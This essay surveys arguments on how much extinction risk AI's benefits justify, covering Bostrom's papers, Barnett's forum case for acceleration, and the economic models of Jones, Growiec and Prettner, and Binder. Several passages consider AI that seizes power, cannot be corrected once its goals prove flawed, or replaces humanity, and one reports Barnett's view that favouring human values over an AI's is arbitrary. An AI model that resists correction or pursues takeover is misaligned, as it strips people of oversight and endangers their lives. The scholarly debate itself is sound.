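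Some claims go beyond drug design. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had discovered a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes. Mion reported this claim alongside Amodei's forecast. The New York Times (September 2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. Who deserves credit matters because Amodei expects AI to multiply discoveries such as new gene editors. The discovery is a small example of this if Claude recognized something that people had overlooked, but if it built on what the Danish group had told it, its role was closer to that of a useful colleague.

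A similar argument arose over Google's "AI co-scientist" in 2025. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days it suggested that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses, an answer his team had spent years establishing and had not yet published. New Scientist then pointed out that the system had access to a 2023 paper by the same team that already contained a large part of the idea. Connecting published findings is still valuable, and Amodei thinks hundreds of discoveries could be made that way, but in this case people had already done the experiments that made it possible to find the answer.

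### What more advanced AI would have to do

Current AI mostly helps people find molecules and hypotheses to test. To bring the end of disease much closer, it would have to get better at choosing drug targets, so that more drugs succeed in Phase II trials and beyond.

AGI could take over all of researchers' work, which is close to what Amodei describes. Ideas would then be plentiful, but laboratory capacity could quickly run short. If a million AI biologists each requested one experiment a week, laboratories would have to run more than 50 million a year, and somebody would have to build the robots and breed the mice. Finding willing patients for the trials could be just as hard.

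For superintelligence to go much faster than that, it would have to replace many experiments with predictions, made before the first dose, of what a treatment does in the liver, the brain and an unborn child, and what it does after thirty years. Amodei doubts that any intelligence can predict chaotic systems very far ahead. But medicine may not need such long predictions if a superintelligence could detect and repair new damage every few years, much as in de Grey's plan. No one knows whether it could learn to do those repairs without years of testing on people.

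The risk that the treatments could justify depends on how many years of life they add. A 35-year-old who expects to live to 75 has 40 years left, and would have 115 left if the gamble paid off and they lived to 150. The break-even risk of immediate death is then about 65 percent. It is 97 percent in Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to launch superintelligence, which assumes 1,400 years of life.

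These figures also assume that people get the treatments. Amodei hopes perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and says this would take a huge effort. He argues that people generally get to use medicines once they exist. The example of hepatitis C suggests access can take longer. Pills that cure nearly everyone in about three months went on sale in 2013 and 2014, but according to the World Health Organization's *Global hepatitis report 2024*, only about 20 percent of people with the disease had received treatment by the end of 2022, and nearly two-thirds had never been diagnosed.

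A treatment for aging would have more buyers, since everyone ages and most voters would want it. But it might be much harder to deliver than a pill, especially if it involved replacing cells or reprogramming each organ separately. For the people waiting, a year's delay in delivering a treatment is as deadly as a year's delay in discovering it, and governments can speed up delivery without taking any extra risk with AI.

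## Bostrom's 2003 argument about delay and the later case for acceleration

In *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper published in *Utilitas* nearly two decades before ChatGPT, Bostrom (2003) asked what humanity loses if it delays developing advanced technology.

### The cost of waiting

A civilization that spread beyond Earth could support life with the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about $10^{13}$ stars. If each could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold $10^{23}$ people at a time. Assuming they live for about a century, each second of delay prevents more than ten trillion lives. If people could live as computer simulations, a computer powered by one star might run $10^{25}$ human minds, and each second of delay would prevent about $10^{29}$ lives.

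Bostrom thinks a utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, should care more about preventing existential catastrophe than about speeding up technology, even though speed seems to matter more than almost anything else. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limits its potential, so it would lose nearly all of the future. A delay would lose only a small part, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically change when a technology arrives by only years or decades.

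Suppose the future lasts $T$ years and each year is equally valuable. A delay of $d$ years loses a fraction $d/T$ of it. If the delay also cuts the risk of catastrophe by $\Delta p$, it is worthwhile whenever

$$\Delta p > \frac{d}{T}.$$

If $T$ is a billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years". By the same formula, a one-year delay is justified if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. He concludes that a utilitarian who counts future lives should put safety first whenever it conflicts with speed.

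Such a utilitarian might still oppose some delays to AI, because waiting leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If these had a 0.1 percent chance per year of ending civilization, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk, so it would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that.

### When existing people come first

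Bostrom then considers a utilitarian with a person-affecting view. Bostrom's version of this view counts people who will come to exist as well as those alive now, but gives no weight to lives that extinction would prevent from starting.

If nobody alive in 2003 could live long enough to benefit from space colonization, extinction would deprive each of those six billion people of about 40 years of life. Bostrom puts this loss in the same broad range as the harm from world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would be very important, but a person-affecting utilitarian might reasonably decide she could do more good elsewhere.

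The calculation changes if some people now alive might survive that long. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1 percent, given how often technological forecasts have been wrong. The survivors might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds, and even a 1 percent chance of that could be worth more than an ordinary life. This assumes that extra years and abilities don't lose value as they accumulate. Bostrom noted that money does, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means, but he saw no clear reason why the same must be true of longer lives and greater mental powers.

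Speed therefore matters to the person-affecting utilitarian, because the technology has to arrive while existing people are still alive. Safety also matters more to her than before, because a catastrophe would take away their chance of a very long life. She has to balance their risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom does not work out where the balance lies in the 2003 paper, but he takes up that question in his 2026 calculation of when to launch superintelligence.

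### The dragon-tyrant

*Astronomical Waste* largely assumes that much longer lives would be good. Bostrom (2005), in *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*, defends that assumption with a story. A dragon demands 10,000 people every evening, and its appetite eventually grows to 100,000, roughly the daily toll that Bostrom attributes to aging. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims, and his adviser on morality argues that being eaten gives human life its dignity. Engineers work out how to build a missile that could kill the dragon, but the king ignores their petitions until a public hearing, where a small boy cries for his grandmother. The missile takes twelve years to build and kills the dragon.

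The dragon in Bostrom's fable stands for aging. He argues that teaching people to accept death made sense while nobody could do anything about it, but that this teaching now gets in the way of research. He writes that if a cure took 25 years to arrive instead of 24, the number of additional deaths would exceed the population of Canada. He wants to extend healthy life and sees no point in adding years of frailty.

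The adviser's phrases come mostly from real opponents of life extension. Bostrom cites Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council and thought that awareness of death helps people take life seriously. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued more carefully in 1973 that someone who lived forever with the same character would eventually run out of things worth wanting. Even if Williams was right, that is a reason to let people stop living after several centuries and hardly justifies wanting them to die at 80. A more practical worry is that dictators would also stop dying. Killing a dragon has no such side effect, so the analogy with aging is weak here.

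The fable makes a better case for starting research early than for taking risks at the end. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist tells the king that the missile is ready. At 100,000 deaths a day, launching that night would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by about four years and lead to 146 million more deaths. The king orders another round of checks. The extra week is worthwhile if the checks cut the chance of a miss by about half a percentage point. Afterwards he regrets that the project started so late, but not that he waited the extra week. An AI catastrophe could be worse than a miss, because there might be nobody left to try again.

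The engineers are less careful with bystanders. One of their test missiles hits a hospital and kills several hundred people, and the tests continue while bodies are still in the rubble. The dragon kills far more people than that, but nobody asked the patients whether they accepted the risk of the tests.

### Whether possible people count

Person-affecting views start from the common intuition that if a couple decides not to have a child, no child misses out. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that morality favors making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. Most people also think that parents have no duty to create a happy child, but that it would be wrong to create one who would only suffer.

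Counting possible people can also have unpleasant consequences. Parfit pointed out that a large enough population whose lives were barely worth living would have more total wellbeing than ten billion flourishing people. He called this the repugnant conclusion. *Astronomical Waste* raises the related worry that the eight billion people now alive count for almost nothing next to $10^{23}$ possible people. Some supporters of faster AI development reject the impersonal view for this reason alone.

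The best-known objection to person-affecting views is the non-identity problem, which Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child now and gives it a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, and could have given that child a better start. Her decision doesn't make her child worse off, because that child would never have existed if she had waited. Yet most people think she had a good reason to wait.

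Government policies raise the same problem, because they affect when people meet and conceive children. If a government uses up the world's resources, within a couple of centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a more careful policy. On a strict person-affecting view, the government has harmed none of the people alive then, however badly they live.

The philosopher John Broome showed that neutrality about new people also causes a logical problem. Imagine three worlds that differ only in the life of one child. In world A the child doesn't exist, in B the child has a decent life, and in C a wonderful one. If adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, A is as good as B and also as good as C, so B and C must be equally good. But C is plainly better, because the same child is better off there. A defender can reply that A is unrankable against B and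 C rather than equal to them, which avoids the contradiction but gives up an overall ranking.

If a person-affecting view counts only people alive today, it implies that a policy that will poison children born in 2050 does no harm that matters, which is hard to believe. Some philosophers therefore count more people, for example everyone who will exist whatever people decide now. But the choice of when to build superintelligence would change the identity of nearly everyone conceived afterward, so this group would include few people beyond those already alive.

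Another option, close to the definition in *Astronomical Waste*, is to count everyone who will ever exist. This protects the children of 2050, but it makes who counts depend on the decision itself. If humanity waits a century to launch superintelligence, billions of people will be born first, and they will have a claim to a safe launch. If it launches today, those particular people will never exist, so it can't have wronged them by failing to wait. This view supports being careful with the people who do come to exist, but it gives little reason to wait for their sake.

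Parfit also asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. If only existing people's lifespans matter, the two wars differ only by the deaths of the last 1 percent. Parfit thought this difference was far greater than the one between peace and the first war, because the second war also ends human history. Readers who agree with him give some weight to lives that may never begin. Others may reach a similar conclusion without doing so, because many living people want their grandchildren, and humanity, to outlast them. If those wishes matter too, the harm of extinction to living people goes beyond the years of life they lose.

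### The forum case for acceleration

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of its members are longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a moral priority, and they often cite *Astronomical Waste* as a reason to slow AI down. Matthew Barnett, one of their most persistent critics on the movement's online forum, sets out many of his views in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of short posts.

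Barnett used to work at Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI models and hopes to automate all work. This gives him a financial interest in faster progress, although he had argued publicly against slowing AI for about two years before co-founding the company. He has special concern for the people he cares about and for living people generally, and a utilitarian concern for everyone else, including any AI systems whose interests matter.

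His most direct argument compares the deaths a pause might prevent with those that would occur during it. In one exchange he supposed that AI had a 2 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve that chance. He estimated that about 680 million people, or 8.3 percent of the world's population, would die during the pause. On average, each person's risk from AI would fall by one percentage point, but they would face an 8.3 percent chance of dying before AI could help.

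The comparison already includes the deaths of everyone now alive if AI causes extinction, so the dispute is about how much a pause would reduce that risk. On Barnett's figures, a pause would have to cut the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points per year of delay to prevent more deaths than it caused. His opponent in the debate expected a larger reduction, which would reverse the result. Barnett put the chance that AI would kill him within 20 years at around 4 percent. If so, even a ten-year pause that eliminated the risk would cause more deaths than it prevented. If the risk were 30 percent, a ten-year pause that removed a third of it would be worthwhile.

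The 8.3 percent is also close to an upper limit, because it is calculated as if AI would prevent every one of those deaths. If AI prevented only the two-thirds that de Grey blames on aging, the figure would fall to about 5.5 percent. The comparison also treats all deaths as equally bad, which is reasonable if everyone who survives will live for centuries. If AI only eliminated the diseases of aging and added about 17 years, an average person would lose roughly 57 years to extinction, while someone who died during the pause would lose about 17. Adjusting for that alone cuts the 8.3 percent to about 2.5 percent. On Barnett's assumptions, a pause would still do more harm than good, but by a much smaller margin.

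Critics also ask what gives AI companies the right to risk eight billion lives. Barnett replies that he judges actions by their results and puts little weight on the distinction between causing deaths and allowing them. Some supporters of acceleration compare a government that blocks AI to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation. This comparison leaves out the risk that AI could kill everyone, not just the patients it is meant to save.

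Barnett doesn't think the astronomical numbers decide the question either. An asteroid that wiped out intelligent life on Earth would leave nobody to settle the galaxy, but AI systems that replaced humanity could settle it themselves. He says human extinction would be a devastating tragedy for the people who died, but he considers it largely arbitrary, from an impartial perspective, to privilege human values over those of AI. He says he would try to respect an AI's autonomy even if he strongly disagreed with its values. He doubts that anyone can predict which kind of civilization would be better over billions of years, so he gives more weight to foreseeable effects, such as faster medical progress.

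Uncertainty alone isn't enough to make the far future drop out of the calculation. Let $e$ be the fraction of the future's value that humanity should expect to lose if AI replaces it. The condition for a worthwhile delay becomes

$$e \times \Delta p > \frac{d}{T}.$$

Even if $e$ were only 0.1 percent, reducing risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 10,000 years. Barnett's argument requires the expected loss to be almost exactly zero, or AI to be the better successor. He thinks AI could be better or worse than humanity and sees no reason to assume either. His critics answer that AI may not be conscious, and that a system willing to seize power might use it for something worthless. They also argue that a handover to AI could be irreversible, whereas a few years of research might reveal what these systems are like. This last reply is hard to dismiss because it applies even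 if we have no idea whether AI would be the better successor.

Barnett objects that this reasoning, applied consistently, would have delayed the Industrial Revolution. He thinks people should judge AI much as they judge other general-purpose technologies, which usually improve lives. He takes a similar view of human genetic engineering and cloning. He doesn't think every technology is good, and he considers factory farming an enormous harm. He also accepts that AI needs safety measures and some regulation.

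This comparison is weak because people learned to manage earlier technologies by surviving their failures, and they might not get a second attempt with superintelligence. Engineers, for example, built safer steam boilers after earlier ones exploded. Barnett thinks people probably would get a second attempt, because he expects many AI systems to compete under laws and norms, much as people do, with no single system able to take over. If he is right, AI is much more like an ordinary technology, but then most of the argument depends on his forecast.

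He also suspects that most people care less about the human species than longtermists suppose. In one thought experiment, everyone alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the Earth. In the alternative, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and new humans take over. He expects most people to prefer the first, and they probably would. But the example makes people weigh the survival of the species against extreme suffering. If they had to choose between a hundred good years followed by human extinction and 99 good years with humanity continuing, many would surely give up the last year.

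Barnett accepts that delay would make sense for someone who put the risk of extinction very high, for example above 50 percent. For those who put it below about 15 percent, he thinks acceleration is the better choice for people alive today. He cites Charles Jones's model of growth, longevity and extinction risk in support, and notes that unusually risk-averse people might still prefer to wait.

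## Charles Jones's model of growth, longevity and extinction risk

Charles Jones, whose work Barnett cites, is a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, he asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. His answer depends heavily on whether AI brings faster growth or longer lives.

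### How long to run the AI

In the first version of the model, people can run an advanced AI for $T$ years and then switch it off for good. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate $g$, and each year there is a chance $\delta$ that everyone dies. Consumption therefore rises from $c_0$ to $c_0e^{gT}$, and the chance of surviving is $e^{-\delta T}$. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that consumption stays constant afterwards.

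A planner chooses $T$ to maximize expected utility. Utility $u(c)$ measures how good a year of life is at consumption $c$, and death counts as zero. To compare lives with growth, Jones expresses the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption:

$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c},$$

where $u'(c)$ is the extra utility from a little more consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as $\delta\,v(c)$, the expected loss of life, is no more than $g$, the gain in consumption.

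Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at $10 million, a typical figure, which comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth. If the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, while growth adds 10 percent, so people should switch the AI on. At 2 percent, the equivalent loss is 12 percent and they should leave it off. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. He chose 10 percent growth, five times the long-run American rate, to favor the case for AI.

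Even at a risk of 1 percent, people should eventually switch the AI off, because a year of life becomes more valuable as they get richer. How soon they should do so depends on the shape of the utility function.

### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

Jones uses a standard function,

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

which becomes $\bar{u} + \log c$ when $\gamma = 1$. The coefficient of risk aversion, $\gamma$, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones chooses the constant $\bar{u}$ so that a year of life today is worth six years' consumption.

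With log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. A year of life becomes worth ten years' consumption only after consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The planner accepts a 1 percent annual risk of extinction for those 40 years, which adds up to a one-in-three chance.

The result is very different when $\gamma = 2$. Utility is then $7 - 1/c$, where $c$ is consumption relative to today's level, so a year of life has a utility of 6 today and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. The planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. Jones prefers values of $\gamma$ above 1, as do most macroeconomists.

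How much risk people should accept also depends on their income. With $\gamma = 2$, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption, so they should accept the 2 percent yearly risk that the average American refuses. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year at 13 times their consumption and should refuse even a 1 percent risk. A billionaire gains almost nothing from further growth, so in this model only a longer life could justify much risk for them.

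### What longer life adds

The second version of the model includes mortality. The planner either uses AI permanently or never uses it. Using it brings a single, immediate risk of extinction, and if people survive, they get faster growth and perhaps a lower mortality rate $m$. With starting consumption set to 1, welfare is

$$U(g,m) = N_0\left[\frac{\bar{u}}{\rho-b+m} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho-b+m+(\gamma-1)g}\right],$$

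where $N_0$ is the population, $\rho$ the discount rate and $b$ the birth rate. The largest risk worth taking is

$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U(g_0,m_0)}{U(g_{ai},m_{ai})},$$

with the subscript 0 for life without AI. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and mortality is 1 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 100. He sets $\rho - b$ at 1 percent. His cutoffs are as follows.

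| Risk aversion $\gamma$ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the row for $\gamma = 2$, welfare per person without AI is $7/0.02 - 1/0.04 = 325$. With 10 percent growth and the same mortality, it is $7/0.02 - 1/0.12 \approx 341.7$, so the cutoff is $1 - 325/341.7$, or 4.9 percent. Also halving mortality raises welfare to $7/0.015 - 1/0.115 \approx 458$ and the cutoff to 29 percent. Longer life accounts for most of that 29 percent, since the cutoff would still be about 26 percent if AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent.

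In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from his Stanford research institute, SIEPR, Jones describes the change as a jump from 4 percent to 25 percent or more. It happens because, he says, longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". If AI added half a percentage point to the yearly risk of extinction but took half a point off ordinary mortality, a person's chance of being alive in any later year would stay the same. A longer life adds whole years, whereas extra wealth only improves years that are already nearly as good as they can get.

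Tom Houlden (2024) shows in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* that the figure of about 25 percent also follows from the simple gamble between a short life and a long one. With a discount rate of 1 percent, a life with 1 percent mortality is worth 50 present years, and a life with 0.5 percent mortality is worth about 67. The break-even risk is $1 - 50/66.7$, or 25 percent.

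The birth rate $b$ appears in Jones's formula because his planner counts people born later. The formula depends only on the difference between the discount rate $\rho$ and $b$, so setting $b$ to zero and $\rho$ to 1 percent leaves every number in the table unchanged. Someone with a person-affecting view who discounts at 1 percent should therefore accept the same risks.

### What halving mortality assumes

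Jones assumes that the risk of death is the same at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200. Actual death rates rise with age, and halving them would add only about seven years. If AI raised life expectancy from 100 to 107 in his formula, the cutoff for $\gamma = 2$ would be about 8 percent instead of 29. The 29 percent cutoff requires AI to slow or reverse aging, which many biologists doubt it will do soon.

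On the other hand, the average living person has about 40 years left, far less than the starting life expectancy of 100. Using 40 years in the same formula makes the gamble more attractive. The cutoff is 40 percent if the 40 years are doubled. If they are extended to 1,400, it is 72 percent, compared with 97 percent from simply counting years.

Jones lowers $\rho - b$ from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which gives much more weight to later years and later people. For $\gamma = 2$ and infinite consumption, the cutoff then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if mortality stays the same, because extinction destroys more of what the planner values. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff instead rises from 30 to 91 percent.

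Much of that rise comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts all the additional people. When he instead fixes the number of births each year, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. He uses this example to show that faster population growth isn't essential to his point, but 50 percent is far below 91 percent.

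Even 50 percent seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put safety first. The conclusions differ because Jones's planner has to use AI now or give up its benefits forever, whereas Bostrom's utilitarian can wait. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay until nobody can reduce the risk any further. He also notes that his planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. People who think extinction is worse, as Parfit did, should accept less risk than the table suggests.

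### Growth without AI and the option to wait

In the first version of Jones's model, switching off the AI ends all economic growth, which makes AI look more valuable than it is. Houlden added ordinary growth of 2 percent a year while the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent growth from AI and a 1 percent yearly extinction risk, this reduced the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and the total risk from about 31 percent to 14. In another case, the change led the planner not to use AI at all.

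Jones modeled a six-month pause, assuming that AI would bring 30 percent growth and that the pause would cut its yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raised welfare, by up to 3.27 percent, only when risk aversion was low and either the discount rate was also low or the pause achieved the larger reduction in risk. Otherwise, the delay in growth lowered welfare by more than the extra safety raised it. More risk-averse planners gain less from a pause because they run the AI for a much shorter time. By Jones's rule, a planner with $\gamma = 2$ would run this AI for only about five years, so a slightly lower yearly risk makes little difference.

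Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause. If the yearly risk falls by about 10 percent for each year of waiting, a five-year pause lowers it from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. He originally found that pausing was worthwhile only with low risk aversion, but in August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and pausing is worthwhile in more cases under the corrected version. These calculations exclude any medical benefit from AI, including the lives it might have saved during the pause.

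Damon Binder's 2021 model of AGI deployment, which Houlden mentions as an alternative, concentrates on survival. Suppose that launching AI kills everyone with probability $p$, that safety research reduces $p$ at a rate $k$ per year, and that people who wait face a yearly chance $h$ of dying from something else. Waiting another year improves the chance of a safe launch by $kp$, but loses a fraction $h$ of the existing chance, $1-p$. The two balance when

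$$p = \frac{h}{h+k}.$$

For humanity as a whole, $h$ is the chance of extinction from other causes. If that is 0.1 percent a year and safety research reduces the launch risk by 10 percent a year, humanity should wait until the risk falls to about 1 percent. A selfish developer would use his own chance of dying instead. If that is 2.5 percent a year, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life, he would launch once the risk fell to 20 percent.

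Better safety research could therefore backfire. If it cut the launch risk from 30 percent to 15, the selfish developer would launch, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait. His launch would increase the danger if he would otherwise have waited long enough for a more careful developer to launch first.

### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limits

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find that people should accept far less risk than Jones does. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider catastrophes that come long after launch. They divide the risk into the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives ($p_1$), that it takes over important decisions ($p_2$), that its goals conflict with human welfare ($p_3$), and that AI with good goals at first can't be corrected when they turn out to be flawed ($p_4$). The total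 is

$$P(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2\left[p_3 + (1-p_3)p_4\right].$$

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the total is about 19 percent.

In the main case, the risk aversion coefficient is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI raises growth to 30 percent a year. A planner should then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If AI were certain to cause extinction later, using it would be worthwhile only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. With log utility, the planner would accept an immediate risk of 45 percent.

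The 0.28 percent limit depends heavily on how they value life. They set utility to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth roughly 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. Using Jones's value of life and keeping their other assumptions would raise the limit to about 16 percent, so growth alone would justify a fairly large risk even with bounded utility.

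Growiec and Prettner also respond to Jones's argument about mortality. They accept that AI could reduce other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, but point out that it could also make them worse. They add that these dangers are tiny compared with the danger from AI, since humanity could expect to survive for many thousands of years without AI. That is a good reply for someone worried about the survival of the species, but it doesn't answer the person-affecting argument, because a person with 40 years left faces a far greater risk of dying than humanity does of going extinct.

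They also calculate how much people should pay for safety if AI is coming anyway. With log utility, a planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption in this case grows by 30 percent a year, so people would be only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been.

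### How much to spend on safety

Jones took up the same question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes that AI will be developed and gives no weight to future generations in his main calculation. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. He compares this with the COVID pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of the population.

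How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Unlimited spending could eliminate half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2 and a discount rate of 1 percent, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

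| Assumption | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of them. Optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the simulations, and Gilson (2026) puts 1 percent at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. In a third of the simulations, optimal spending was zero because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.1 percent would be too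 small to justify any spending.

The model's weakest input is the effectiveness of safety spending. Nobody knows how much spending a year's GDP on AI safety would reduce the risk, and researchers might not be able to use hundreds of billions of dollars well at first. But Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Even if Jones's average were a hundred times too high, the United States alone should spend about $25 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to race even if all would be better off slowing down. He suggests taxing the chips that run AI and using the money for safety research.

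Spending this much on safety is compatible with accepting a 29 percent risk. The possibility of a longer life justifies taking more risk, but it also makes survival more valuable. For someone who expects 200 more years if AI goes well, removing one percentage point of risk adds two years of life on average, compared with less than five months for someone who expects 40 more years. People who hope AI will cure aging therefore have more reason than most to pay for safety work, at least if it doesn't delay AI.

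## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to launch superintelligence

In Jones's model, a planner decides whether to use AI and for how long. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper (version 1.0) that Bostrom released in February 2026, is about when to launch superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but some of the people it could have saved will die in the meantime.

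### Scope and the surgery comparison

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He also limits the calculation to what he calls "mundane" considerations, which most educated people would not find outlandish once they accept that the technology is possible. He leaves out "arcane" ones, such as the possibility that the world is a simulation, the existence of aliens, theology and the moral status of digital minds. He thinks these matter, but that including them would obscure some simpler points. He treats the launch as a single event, although AI is more likely to spread through the economy in steps.

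The paper is partly a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. Other critics have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because people who forgo superintelligence will still grow old and die, while someone who declines to play Russian roulette avoids the danger.

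His alternative is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months. The risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds it will bring many years of better health. Whether and when to operate depends on four factors, each of which has a counterpart in the models: the patient's attitude to risk, how much they care about later years, how much better they would feel afterwards, and whether a more skillful surgeon is likely to become available.

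Bostrom writes in the PDF of the paper that it "becomes clear" that people alive today have a higher life expectancy if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the copy on the forum LessWrong, he writes that this "becomes plausible". The second wording fits the paper better because the result depends on assumptions about medicine and safety research that nobody can check yet. A note at the top of the forum copy says that readers should not fixate on the numbers and that the companion analysis from the impersonal view might never get done.

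### Launching now or never

The first model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Let $m_0$ be the mortality hazard without superintelligence and $m_1$ the hazard after a successful launch. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Without superintelligence, a person can expect $q_0/m_0$ quality-adjusted years. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, the person can expect $(1-x)\,q_1/m_1$. Launching is better when

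$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

This adds quality of life to the break-even rule for the simple gamble. Bostrom assumes 40 remaining years of life and gets the following cutoffs.

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 60-year row is for a future in which medicine improves but aging continues. Its 20 extra years are close to the 17 that Ashwin and colleagues calculated for eliminating the diseases of aging. Quality of life matters far more in this row, because 60 years at double quality are worth 120 ordinary years. Someone who doubts that AI will cure aging could still accept a two-in-three risk of death, but only if they expected life to become twice as good.

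Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative figure. Most deaths among healthy 20-year-olds have external causes, such as accidents, and superintelligence might prevent many of those too. Uploaded people with backup copies could live far longer. The figure is conservative only if rejuvenation works, which he assumes.

The risk $x$ is the chance of extinction, or more generally the expected share of people who die because of the launch. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate an even higher chance of building one, plausibly as high as 100 percent. If such a system had a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, the risk of death from building it would still be below the 97 percent cutoff. But this reasoning holds only if the survivors get their 1,400 years, which a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not provide.

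The paper's 97 percent cutoff is of little use in deciding what to do, because it leaves out the option of launching later. Similarly, a patient who would accept a 50 percent risk of dying in surgery should still wait if a much better surgeon is arriving next week.

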